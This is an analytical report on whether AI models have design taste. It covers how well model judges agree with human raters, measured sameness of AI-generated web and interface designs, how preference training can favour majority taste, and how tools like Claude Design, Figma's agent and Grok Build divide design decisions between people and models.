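A judge can agree with people fairly often on average and still have no skill at difficult choices. Suppose half the pairs in a test have an obvious winner and the other half are close. A judge that always gets the obvious pairs right and guesses at random on the rest will match the majority about 75% of the time. GPT-5.4's kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 74% agreement, so it may have guessed on the close pairs, though the figure alone doesn't establish that. The reshuffled middle ranks in *UXBench* are also what one would expect from judges that are weaker on close pairs.

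Other failures come from what the judge is shown. *WebVR* (2026), a test in which models recreate web pages from videos, compared model judges with the consensus of five UX and interface experts on 50 examples. Judges agreed with the experts most often when they had both the code and a video of the finished page. With only the code, they struggled to tell good pages from bad and sometimes gave high scores to pages that were blank because of an error. With only the video, they weren't sensitive enough to separate the better models.

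Models used as judges may also favour models from their own family. In *ArtifactsBench*, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the main scoring, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top two places. They may have deserved those places, since the team reports that a second judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, ranked the models in much the same order. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a Gemini model also graded many Gemini outputs, and the paper warns that its agreement figures may depend on the judge. That judge assessed only whether outputs such as images and videos were correct, which ought to be easier than assessing their beauty, but it agreed with people in only 70.8% of cases overall and 66.5% for images.

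Some of this is random error, which averaging can reduce. For *PrefIx* (2026), researchers had several model judges rate the experience of people working with AI agents. For ratings of the overall experience, a single judge's reliability was about 0.51, where 1 is perfect. Averaging the judges raised it to about 0.81, as the standard formula predicts for four judges (4 × 0.51/(1 + 3 × 0.51)). Five volunteers rated 20 of the same interactions, and the correlations between their average ratings and the models' ranged from 0.52 to 0.78, depending on what they were rating. However, averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, such as overrating designs with gradients, and it makes that error more consistent.

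Benji Taylor wrote only that models are getting good at picking up human taste, and the evidence mostly supports him if "getting good" means improving. GPT-5.5 agreed with people noticeably more than GPT-5.4 did, and blind voters strongly prefer recent models' work to that of models from a few years ago. The evidence supports him less well if he meant that models are already as good as the people whose taste they are learning. In the one interface study in this report that allows a direct comparison, the better model was still behind a typical expert. Newer models have since overtaken both that model and GPT-5.4, and they may do better.

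Taste also differed between trained readers and the public. A model judge could probably spare the designer with eighty home-screen concepts from looking at the worst forty. There is much less evidence that it could choose between the last two as well as she can, or predict whether the client's customers would make the same choice.

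## Whether designs made by models look alike

In a design arena, people judge one pair of pages at a time, so a model could win most of its votes by making nearly the same attractive page for everyone. A bakery owner who was delighted with that page might like it less if she saw that the dentist next door had the same one. Votes on single pages can't show how much AI outputs resemble one another across users and models. Taste includes choosing what suits a particular job, which is part of what clients pay designers for. A model that gives the bakery and the dentist the same page may have learned what people like on average, but it lacks this part of taste.

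### The looks people recognise

The best descriptions of these looks come from Anthropic, whose own models produce them. Its *Prompting best practices* includes an instruction that developers can give Claude to avoid what users call the "AI slop" aesthetic. The instruction lists purple gradients on white backgrounds, predictable layouts, and typefaces such as Inter, Roboto and Arial. In it, Anthropic also warns Claude that it still tends to converge on certain choices, such as the typeface Space Grotesk.

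Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes a newer house style with a warm cream background, headings in a serif typeface such as Georgia or Playfair, occasional italics, and terracotta or amber accents. The style appears in slide decks as well as on websites. Anthropic thinks it suits restaurants, magazines and portfolios but not dashboards, financial apps or healthcare. A designer who used it for a hospital's booking system would be showing poor taste, even if the result looked good.

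According to Fast Company, Claude Design, the tool that Anthropic launched in April, has an aesthetic that is "replicating across the internet". The article doesn't describe it, but it is probably the cream style or something close to it. Blumenrose's signs of an AI-made site include gradients, floating dashboards and "pills" (small rounded labels). In *The web is losing its personality*, the design engineer Ahmad Shadeed adds blurry blobs of colour, headlines that fade into focus, shadows that end abruptly, and secondary text that uses "no" a lot.

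AI-made flyers are recognisable too, but they look nothing like the cream websites. A writer in Commonweal describes six typefaces, brushstroke effects, meaningless icons, flames and confetti. AI seems to have a different default style for each kind of job. Lists like these may exaggerate how alike AI designs look, because people notice the ones that show the signs and mistake the others for human work.

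### How pleasing the majority leads to sameness

Training on preferences can produce sameness even if the reward model is accurate. Suppose 60% of people prefer a plain page and 40% an ornate one, and everybody votes accordingly. A single reward model fitted to all their votes will score the plain page higher by

ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

because that is the gap at which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that plain will win 60% of the time, as it does.

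The developer then trains the language model to score highly, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier habits. If the training works perfectly, the new probability of each kind of page is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model used to make plain and ornate pages equally often, and β is 0.1, the new odds are

plain : ornate = exp(0.405/0.1) : 1 = 57.7 : 1

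The model now makes plain pages about 98% of the time. With a β of 1, it would have made them 60% of the time, in line with the votes. The weak penalty exaggerates the majority's preference, so the 40% who like ornate pages hardly ever get one.

Making some pages ornate at random wouldn't help much. If 60% of users prefer plain pages and the rest prefer ornate ones, a model that made 60% of its pages plain at random would give users their preferred kind 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that made nearly all its pages plain would do so almost 60% of the time. Near-uniformity is therefore the best policy for a model that has no information about its users and gets one vote from each. If it had information about each user's preference, it could give all of them the kind they prefer.

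The example also leaves out the effect of repeated exposure. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) cites research in which people preferred typical designs at first sight but atypical ones after seeing them repeatedly. Quick votes may therefore favour designs that people will tire of once they have seen them in many shops.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, a study of text only, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 people's judgments of each answer or pair of answers to open-ended questions. Existing reward models and model judges matched people's ratings less well when the raters disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. If the same is true of design, reward models' scores become less reliable as people's tastes diverge.

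Training on preferences may not be the main cause of the sameness people see. Most researchers blame the later stages of training, which include preference training, but some recent work traces sameness to the earlier stage, when a model learns to predict the most likely continuation of existing text. A page made of likely choices will look like many other pages. Website-building tools also add their own templates and ready-made components. Changing the reward model would do little about either cause.

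### Sameness in interfaces

The largest direct measurement is in *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 160 briefs for interfaces such as dashboards, forms and settings pages. The briefs came in pairs with the same goal but different kinds of business. Human designers worked from the same briefs.

A program then scored how different two designs were, from 0 to 1, based on layout and colour scheme. It was designed to ignore changes in wording or icons. To check the program, the researchers labelled 100 pairs of designs as distinct or not. Given one pair of each kind, it would score the distinct pair higher about 85% of the time.

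| | Difference from other companies' models, same brief | Difference between its own designs for paired briefs | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.646 | 0.472 | 99.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.643 | 0.603 | 97.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.579 | 0.634 | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.574 | 99.2% |
| Average of 15 models | 0.592 | 0.581 | 97.2% |
| Human designers | 0.764 | 0.902 | 98.0% |

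The models met the requirements about as well as the human designers did, but their designs were much more alike. GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from its competitors' and were also the most like one another, so it has a distinctive style that it uses for nearly everything. Grok 4.7, from Musk's own company, was above average on both measures of difference. The two human designs for a pair of briefs differed more (0.902) than one model's designs for unrelated tasks (0.811 on average).

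Some of the human lead comes from how the researchers made the comparison. The two human designs in a pair may be by different designers, while both designs in a model's pair come from the same model. The designers also adapted published work from inspiration libraries such as Behance, while the models had no references. In the first column, the human figure measures how far the designers' pages were from the models' pages, not from one another, so it could have been just as high if every designer had copied the same fashionable page.

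Still, the gap is large, and using a different model for each brief probably wouldn't close it, since different companies' models made similar pages from the same brief. Rusia and colleagues all work for Kombai, which sells AI tools for interface design and may benefit if general-purpose models seem repetitive. They left the randomness settings at their defaults, ran every model except Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, and didn't ask for variety. Their results therefore show how alike the designs are when nobody asks for anything different, even if the models reason at length.

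Boussioux and colleagues studied 73 graduate students on a course in which each used AI to build a website for a different real business. The course recommended Lovable, a tool that turns a plain-language description into a working site. The marking scheme rewarded "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics".

The businesses ranged from taco trucks to a Saudi industrial contractor, but many of the sites looked alike. The most common layout, a large banner above a grid of uniform cards, appeared on 21 sites, including those of two IT firms, a barber and an app for credit-card rewards. More than half the sites used Playfair Display or Cormorant Garamond for headings, and half used Inter for their main text. Knowing a business's sector removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about its site's style.

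The 73 sites amounted to about 12 distinct designs by the researchers' preferred measure, which is one divided by the average squared similarity across all pairs of sites, including each site paired with itself. The average similarity between two different sites was 0.228, on a scale where 1 means identical. If every pair of different sites had exactly that similarity, with no clusters of lookalikes, the measure would still give only about 15. A low number is partly inevitable because any collection of small-business sites shares menus, photographs and headings.

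The study has no comparable set of sites built without AI. Boussioux and colleagues plan to compare the sites they studied with sites made by design agencies and sites made from templates. Until they do, nobody can tell how much of the sameness came from AI and how much from the genre or the course, where everyone had the same lectures and examples.

On average, the students rated their control over the work at 67 out of 100 and the quality of their sites at 6.1 out of 7, but neither rating had a detectable correlation with how unusual the site was. In a preliminary count made with AI, only 15 of the 440 spoken judgments of the AI's output in nine recorded sessions concerned originality. Students would have needed to see everyone else's pages to know whether their own were generic, and the tool didn't show them those pages.

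The tools may make this worse by giving reasons for their choices. A client who reads that terracotta "reflects your brand's warmth" has little reason to suspect that terracotta is the default. *Design Theater* (2026) tests whether such tools converge on the same colours and layouts while explaining them as choices made for a particular user. It also warns that a measure of similarity can't determine whether the similarity is harmful.

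### Sameness in text

The best-known evidence that different models produce the same things covers only text. Jiang and colleagues gave models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each from every model, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2 on this measure. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

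Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, so they will score as fairly similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, between 20% and 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction. But neither team collected human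 answers, and people asked to describe an iPhone case might also repeat one another.

In the original paper's most famous example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and wrote that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request 750 times across 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers, a weaver in 13.6%, and many rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. They also tested eleven other subjects chosen in advance, from love to the Internet, and found that answers about time were among the least varied.

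That pattern is a little like the plain and ornate pages, in that the models can produce alternatives to the dominant choice but rarely do. A developer who wants more variety can therefore bring out the rarer choices without training a new model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, though they too tested only text.

### Human designers follow fashions too

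Websites were becoming more alike long before models could make them. *The Default Is Not a Design Decision* (hipuku, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which Goree and colleagues used computer vision to compare websites from 2003 to 2019. Layouts grew more alike after 2007, and the average distance between sites fell by more than 30%. The researchers attributed part of the trend to shared code libraries and the need to fit pages onto phones. Shadeed also traces part of the sameness to the 2010s and Bootstrap, a free kit of ready-made page components.

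hipuku says that most business software from the last three years is hard to tell apart, with its cards, its left-hand sidebar and its almost-black grey text. Much of this is what models learned from. It would be odd to say that a model lacks human taste because it copies what human designers have been copying for fifteen years.

Familiar designs can be easier to use. People find settings faster when they are in the usual place, and an original layout could easily make a payroll form worse. A bakery has more to gain from standing out, since its website may be the first thing a customer sees of it. Sameness counts most against a model's taste when the model uses its default style for a job that calls for something distinctive.

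In *Design Creativity Bench*, though, the human designs changed much more than the models' designs when the business changed. Even allowing for the uneven comparison, this suggests that human designers are less repetitive. With models, fewer people also make the design choices. Boussioux and colleagues report that by early 2026 about eight million people used Lovable, which handled some 200,000 new or updated projects a day. A fashion among human designers spreads as one person after another decides to follow it, but when a company releases a model that tends to use a new typeface, thousands of sites can switch to it in a week without anyone deciding that they should.

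Fashions end partly because people tire of them. Blumenrose told Fast Company that he expects more obsessive, elaborate websites that express their makers' personalities. At his firm, people say "AI would never" about choices that only a human designer would make. Such choices are easiest to find while the AI look is so recognisable. A company can collect these choices and train the next model on them, as the article suggests somebody will.

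### Steering a model towards one person's taste

Much of the evidence so far concerns what models do by default, but a user can tell a model what she wants, show it examples, give it a company's brand guide or let it learn from her past choices.

Models seem to follow detailed style instructions well. *Generative UI* (2026) replaced a short passage on style in its system's instructions with longer versions, one called "Wizard Green", that specified colours and fonts. The pages followed the chosen style, and the model adapted the pictures and icons to match. The paper shows example screenshots and gives no success rate, but the examples suggest that a company with a detailed brand guide can get pages that look like its own. Those pages will resemble one another, which is what the company wants.

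Vague instructions work much less well than specific ones. Anthropic says that when a user tells Claude Opus 4.8 not to use cream, or to make a page clean and minimal, the model tends to switch to a different fixed palette. Anthropic recommends either specifying a concrete alternative or having the model propose four distinct visual directions, each with its colours and typeface, for the user to choose from.

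Developers can build this kind of variety into their tools. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) describes a method that gives a model a schema to follow for each page, in addition to the prompt. In a test with ten pages for each prompt, the method made the pages more varied in look and underlying structure for every model tested. This doesn't guarantee that any of the pages will suit a particular person, but it gives her more distinct options to choose from.

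A model also needs that choice to learn her taste. In the example of plain and ornate pages, a single pick would show which kind a user likes, as long as she saw one of each. But if the model makes plain pages 98% of the time, only about 7% of sets of four drafts will include an ornate one. A user who would love an ornate page will usually pick the least plain of four plain ones, and her pick will count as another vote for plain. Training a model for the majority's taste can therefore keep it from getting the evidence it needs to learn a minority's taste.

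Some companies already adapt models to particular customers. Figma trains its models to understand customers' design systems, which are their standard components and rules. Krea, which makes AI tools for creative professionals, worked with the architecture firm Henning Larsen to build an image generator trained on architecture. Krea's co-founder told Fast Company that the architects can now produce more accurate and expressive proposals in less time. This claim comes from the tool's supplier, and the example concerns a profession's needs more than one person's taste.

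The best experimental evidence for personalised style is again about text. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that training a model on one author's complete works made it much better at imitating that author. But most users have much less finished work to offer, and a person's own work doesn't show which of other people's designs they would choose.

None of these results shows that a model can learn an ordinary user's visual taste from their past choices. Researchers could test this fairly simply by holding back some of each person's choices and checking whether a model trained on the rest predicts them better than a model that always predicts the majority's favourite. They would also need to test the model on new kinds of work, since someone who likes ornate wedding invitations may want a plain tax form.

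Even a model that follows instructions perfectly can't act on wishes that users leave out of their requests. In the recorded sessions that Boussioux and colleagues analysed, students said 38 specific wishes aloud before typing their requests, but included only 27 of them. One of the 11 they left out was to have no AI-generated images. As the sessions went on, the students increasingly asked for small changes, using words that would suit almost any business, such as "professional", "modern" and "inviting". *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes "productive friction", the idea that a tool should sometimes slow people down and get them to question its defaults.

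Steering a model is easiest for people who already know a lot about design. Anthropic's sample request for a supplement brand's page specifies colours from pale silver-grey to near-black, a 4-pixel corner radius, widely spaced angular lettering, and no bright accent colours. Claude may well turn that into a distinctive page, but the person who wrote the request had already made many of the decisions that require taste.

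## Who makes design decisions at work

Suppose a bakery owner types only "Make a landing page for my bakery" into an AI tool. She has decided to have a page, and she will decide whether to publish it, but she has left the typeface, colours, spacing, layout, pictures and text to the model. She also hasn't mentioned what she wants the page to achieve, perhaps more orders for wedding cakes, so the model has to guess. If it builds the page around a map and the opening hours, it has more or less chosen her business goal as well.

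Whether models now make design decisions depends on how often people work this way and what they do with the page they get.

### Default, proposal and approval

A model chooses by default when a person leaves something open and never goes back to it. If the owner publishes the model's cream-coloured page without considering its colour, the model chose the colour. A model proposes when it makes several versions and the owner picks one, so the model still determines her options. Approval is her decision to accept or reject the finished page.

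A person and an AI model can each determine part of the same design. For example, someone might choose carefully among four layouts from a model, then approve the page without noticing that all four use the same typeface. That person would have chosen the layout, but the model would have determined the typeface.

Approval is easy to observe, because somebody presses a button, but we learn very little from it about who made the other choices. Changing the default is a better test. Suppose 1,000 bakery owners use a tool that makes cream pages unless told otherwise, and 300 ask for a particular colour while 700 publish whatever they get. If the toolmaker switched the default to pale blue, those 700 pages would turn blue. The model is therefore setting the colour of 70% of the pages, even though the owners approve every page under either default. A toolmaker could easily run this test by giving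 different users different defaults, but none seems to have published one.

### What the tools leave to people

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Design, a tool for making designs, slides and prototypes. Claude builds a first version from a description. The user refines it by talking to Claude, commenting on particular elements, editing them directly, or moving sliders that Claude creates for things like spacing and colour.

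The tool came out of beta on 8 October and is now on every plan, including the free one. Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) reports that people made more than 45 million documents, slide decks and designs, or about two million a day, in the first three weeks or so after the company built these functions into ordinary conversations with Claude. Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for designs, or say how often people changed the first version.

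"Left undirected, Claude picks one of its favorite aesthetics," writes Nate Parrott, the Anthropic designer who built Claude Design, in *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it to explore* (2026). He adds that readers would probably recognise these aesthetics. Anthropic tells customers on its *Claude Design* page, "You're the designer, start to finish," but for the bakery owner this isn't true at the start, and it becomes true only if she begins to object to Claude's choices.

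Parrott directs Claude a great deal. He works out what he wants before he uses it, sometimes by dictating notes on a walk, and advises people to specify fonts and colours or supply images for inspiration. He also recommends asking for ten options. He says most won't be good, but one or two will, and the user can then ask for new versions that combine the best parts. He makes the final touches by hand, because sizing and alignment "are better eyeballed anyway". His remark about the ten options was casual, but it roughly implies that someone who keeps the first one will get a good design perhaps 10% to 20% of the time. This suggests that much of the taste in Parrott's finished work is his own.

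His colleagues don't always have time for this. At one team meeting where people pitched ideas, everybody made slides with Claude Design, often while waiting to present. Someone who presents in ten minutes will probably accept the default typeface, which is sensible for slides that people will see once.

A company can settle many of these choices in advance through its design system. Claude checks its output against the system and corrects mistakes before the user sees them, and an administrator can lock a whole team to one approved version. When a marketer on that team asks for a page, the people who approved the system have already chosen the typeface, maybe years ago. But Claude can also build a design system by reading a company's code and design files. When a company brings over a system from the previous version of Claude Design, Anthropic offers a button that lets Claude tidy the guide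 and components.

Who makes design decisions also depends on when people join a project. In its launch announcement, Anthropic suggested that marketers could create landing pages and then "loop in designers to polish". By that point, a marketer and a model have settled the layout and tone. The designer could start again, but people who ask for polish usually want smaller changes.

Figma's agent works inside the files that designers already use. Fast Company Middle East's *Figma's new agentic design tool is like getting an ultra-fast coworker* describes how a designer can click on a screen and say what to change, ask for several visual directions, or alter the spacing of every progress bar in an app at once. The Next Web's *Figma builds its own AI assistant that can design alongside you on the canvas* reports that Figma tuned some of the underlying models for design and says they understand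 layout and visual hierarchy better than general models do. The agent can also build reusable tools, such as one that lays out dashboards, according to Design Compass' *Figma Design Agent Upgrade* (2026). The agent left beta on 6 October. News Wire's *Figma's AI agent is live, what NZ website buyers should ask* (2026) notes that teams can now give it written rules about their design libraries.

Loredana Crisan, Figma's chief design officer, told Fast Company Middle East that "the designer is the one who picks the direction". She also said that an agent can do 80% of the work, and "that last 20% is how you stand out". The first remark places the designer at the start of the job and the second at the end. Somebody has to pick a direction before the agent begins, so a designer who joins for the last 20% works in a direction already chosen by whoever wrote the request, or by the agent.

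Figma's head of AI research, Sumithra Bhakthavatsalam, told Fast Company that off-the-shelf models often can't judge design quality reliably. If that's right, people should keep making design decisions themselves, at least when they use those models. Figma trains its own models, however, so it has a reason to make this claim.

Prices may also affect who decides. Figma's agent began using AI credits the day it left beta, while Parrott points out that editing by hand in Claude Design uses no tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure usage. When every new attempt costs something, users have a small incentive to stop asking sooner and either finish the work themselves or accept what they have.

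SpaceXAI also has a design tool, released in July, that makes landing pages, portfolios and business sites from a message in Grok. It was first available to subscribers on the SuperGrok Heavy plan. xAI's *Introducing Build Mode* (2026) says users can change the layout or "restyle anything" before publishing. By 19 August the tool was on every plan as Grok Build, and xAI's *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026) says the user decides who can open the result.

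The company's showcase is a driving game. Whoever wrote the request asked for an endless forest with no missions or timers, and ended with "Make it feel calm." That person had already decided what to leave out, which is the kind of restraint that benn doubts models have, but left Grok to work out what calm looks like. Grok also draws a cover picture for each published app, which appears wherever someone shares the link. Users can replace it, but someone who has just made a mortgage calculator may never have thought about a cover, so many users probably keep the one Grok drew.

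### Handing over longer jobs

Choosing by default matters more when a model works for hours without anyone watching. Claude's longer tasks now continue in the cloud after the user closes her laptop. They pause for approval before significant actions unless she has turned that setting off, according to *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat, Cowork and Design Into One Interface* (Chen, 2026). "You keep the final say," Anthropic promises in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*. With the setting on, she does, but only over significant actions, which probably don't include choosing a typeface.

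Replit, which makes tools for building apps, introduced a similar arrangement called Missions on 20 November. DesignEng Index's *Week of Nov 16 to 22, 2026* (2026) describes how a user agrees on success criteria, a budget and "approval boundaries" before work starts, after which agents plan, build, test and revise. The user makes her decisions before there is anything to look at. Graham's kind of taste, knowing what to make, would still be useful to her, but an eye for spacing would help only if she put her preferences into the criteria or looked at the result.

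In one of Anthropic's sample requests, Claude would choose what the artwork is for as well as how it looks. The owner of a business asks Claude to find its weakest revenue month, plan a promotion to address it, produce the artwork and prepare the emails, then show the owner everything for approval before anything goes out. The owner would set only the goal of more revenue, which almost every business owner shares.

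Sometimes people can't approve each of an AI's decisions before it takes effect. Fast Company describes Pickford, a start-up whose films change as the audience reacts. A screenwriter writes the original script and character profiles, and AI redirects the story during the screening within set limits. A team watches video of the screenings afterwards and gives the model feedback. Here AI makes creative decisions, though about stories rather than design. A website that rearranged itself for every visitor would raise the same problem for designers, who could set limits and check a sample of the pages but never see them all.

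The evidence on what these tools achieve is mostly about speed. *Anthropic just launched Claude Design, an AI tool that turns prompts into prototypes and challenges Figma*, a news report on the April launch, includes accounts from two early customers. A designer at Brilliant, which makes online courses, said the company's most complex pages took 20 or more prompts to recreate in competing tools and only two in Claude Design. People had already designed those pages, so Claude only had to copy them. The product team at Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, said a week of briefs, mockups and review rounds had shrunk to one conversation. Some of those rounds no doubt wasted time, but each also gave someone a chance to object to a colour or ask why a button was there.

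### What designers report

The investment firms Designer Fund and Foundation Capital surveyed more than 900 designers in over 60 countries. Designer Fund's *AI in Design 2026* (2026) reports that 91% used AI for design tasks every week, up from 54% a year earlier, and that half had shipped AI-generated code to production. The typical respondent regularly used seven AI tools, compared with three in 2025. The sponsors have a stake in the results. Designer Fund has invested in Framer, a website builder and one of the seven companies whose design teams appear in the accompanying case studies.

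Figma and the research firm NewtonX also surveyed 906 designers in five regions. According to a blog post about the results by Artificial Studio (2026), an AI vendor, 72% use generative AI tools. The figure in the investors' survey is 19 percentage points higher, even though its question was about weekly use, which should be a stricter test. With samples of about 900, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four points. The two surveys probably reached different sorts of designers, so neither percentage is a safe estimate for the whole profession.

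Smaller, less formal surveys are broadly consistent with the larger ones. In the spring, UX Tools (2026) surveyed 1,478 people who design or build software. Five of their ten most-used weekly tools were AI tools. The survey's results page carries notices for companies that sell AI design tools. Okta, which makes login software, polled 150 designers at an event in Bangalore and found no standard way of working with AI.

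None of these figures shows who makes the design decisions. A designer can use AI every day and still make every choice herself, and one who ships AI-generated code may have drawn the page by hand first. Figma (2025) surveyed 2,500 designers and developers in seven countries, all of whom used its software, and 78% said AI made them more efficient, as Lee (2025) reports in *Breaking down Figma AI Report 2025*. That doesn't show who decides either, because people can save time by delegating the choices or just the drawing.

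The surveys don't directly cover who makes design decisions, but one includes a question about human judgment. According to Foundation Capital's *How AI is reshaping design in tech*, 80% of the designers in this year's investor survey said human judgment remained essential for creative direction and decisions about quality. This is an opinion about what good work needs, and designers have a stake in it because they are paid for their judgment. Their most common complaint about AI, "unreliable output quality", is a better sign that they are using that judgment, since designers who accepted whatever the model gave them would have little reason to complain.

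But 40% of respondents in the same survey said that product managers and engineers now contribute more to design work. An engineer who has never thought about typefaces is more likely than a designer to accept the one a model suggests. Respondents also said they were working alone more, and the share who thought AI had reduced collaboration rose from 5% to 20% in a year, so at some companies fewer colleagues see a design before it ships. Meanwhile, 73% felt that expectations for output, quality and speed were rising. Some of this has probably increased the number of design choices that models make by default, though the survey didn't measure those choices.

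### Design jobs

Axios reported in July that some companies are shrinking their design teams and relying more on AI-made assets, but it didn't name the companies or say how many there were. In the same article, Brandon Jacoby says that experienced designers are in strong demand and that more of them are leaving full-time jobs to work independently. Jacoby, who left X to work independently himself, doesn't think AI can replace human judgment. He uses AI agents for scheduling and project management so that he can spend his time on design. The two reports could both be accurate, since clients may be competing for a few well-known designers while companies cut the staff who used to produce banners and icons.

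In the investors' survey, half of the design leaders said they now put more emphasis on fluency with AI when they hire, and only 5% said they put less emphasis on the quality of execution. Just 4% said their companies had changed how they pay people. The survey didn't count vacancies or payrolls, so it can't show whether there are more or fewer design jobs than a year ago.

Cutting design jobs can give models more influence even if people still approve everything. If a company goes from ten designers to five and uses AI to publish twice as many pages, each designer has a quarter of the time for each page. She might still approve every page, but she would have to leave more of its design to the model.

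Some designers are also moving into work where they judge AI designs all day without deciding anything for a client. Ben Huffman, the head of the hiring platform Contra, told Fast Company that he expects expert evaluation of AI output to become a huge job category. His company arranges this work, so he would gain if he is right.

### Design at X

Designers at X seem to use AI to make things but decide for themselves what to choose, based on what Taylor and his employer have published. Neither appears to have published anything showing that AI makes final design decisions there.

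The company's advertisements describe the job in those terms. xAI's *Exceptional Designer* (2026), posted a month before X hired Taylor, sought a designer for both X and Grok. The designer would work on products that contain AI, explore and prototype with both traditional and AI-assisted tools, and use research, product data and intuition "to guide decisions". Applicants had to present a portfolio and do a design exercise. SpaceXAI's *Designer*, a later advertisement under the company's new name, repeats the lines about tools and research, so Taylor's arrival doesn't seem to have changed the official description. The company wants taste from other staff too, and SpaceXAI's *Software Engineer*, for a job on the internal platform where researchers train models, calls for builders "with great taste".

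Job advertisements show what an employer wants applicants to believe, which may differ from how the work gets done. John Bai, who designed Grok Bot, has given a more direct account. He came from Cursor, the coding company that SpaceX bought, and may work differently from Taylor's team at X. In August he went through his unused ideas in a video interview for the design newsletter Dive Club, which lists the highlights in *exploring novel interaction patterns for AI agents in Grok Bot*. Bai still starts exploring ideas in Figma and uses agents to streamline the work there. In the interview he compared several of his concepts for the screens that greet new users. He also explained why no two designers at Cursor have the same tools or process, so one designer's habits are a poor guide to how the others there work.

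The most detailed description of Taylor's own practice dates from when he led design at Base. In *Agentation*, an essay introducing a tool of that name, he explains how he built its website and animated demonstrations with Claude. He would try out what Claude produced until something felt off, such as tight spacing or a slightly wrong colour. He would then click on the faulty element, write a note like "needs more padding" and paste it to Claude. Taylor kept overruling the many choices Claude made by default, which took hours, with dozens of rounds for each demonstration and hundreds across the site.

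He was using Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, so he may need fewer rounds today. That would fit his October post about models getting good at picking up human taste. If so, Claude's work would match what he wanted more often, but he would still decide whether it did.

At one point Taylor could tell that an animation on the settings panel felt wrong but couldn't work out why. He switched his tool to its most detailed setting, which records the exact properties of whatever he clicks on, and Claude fixed the animation in one pass. In a footnote he recommends giving the agent a say in one design decision, the format of the notes it receives, because "it knows what context it needs."
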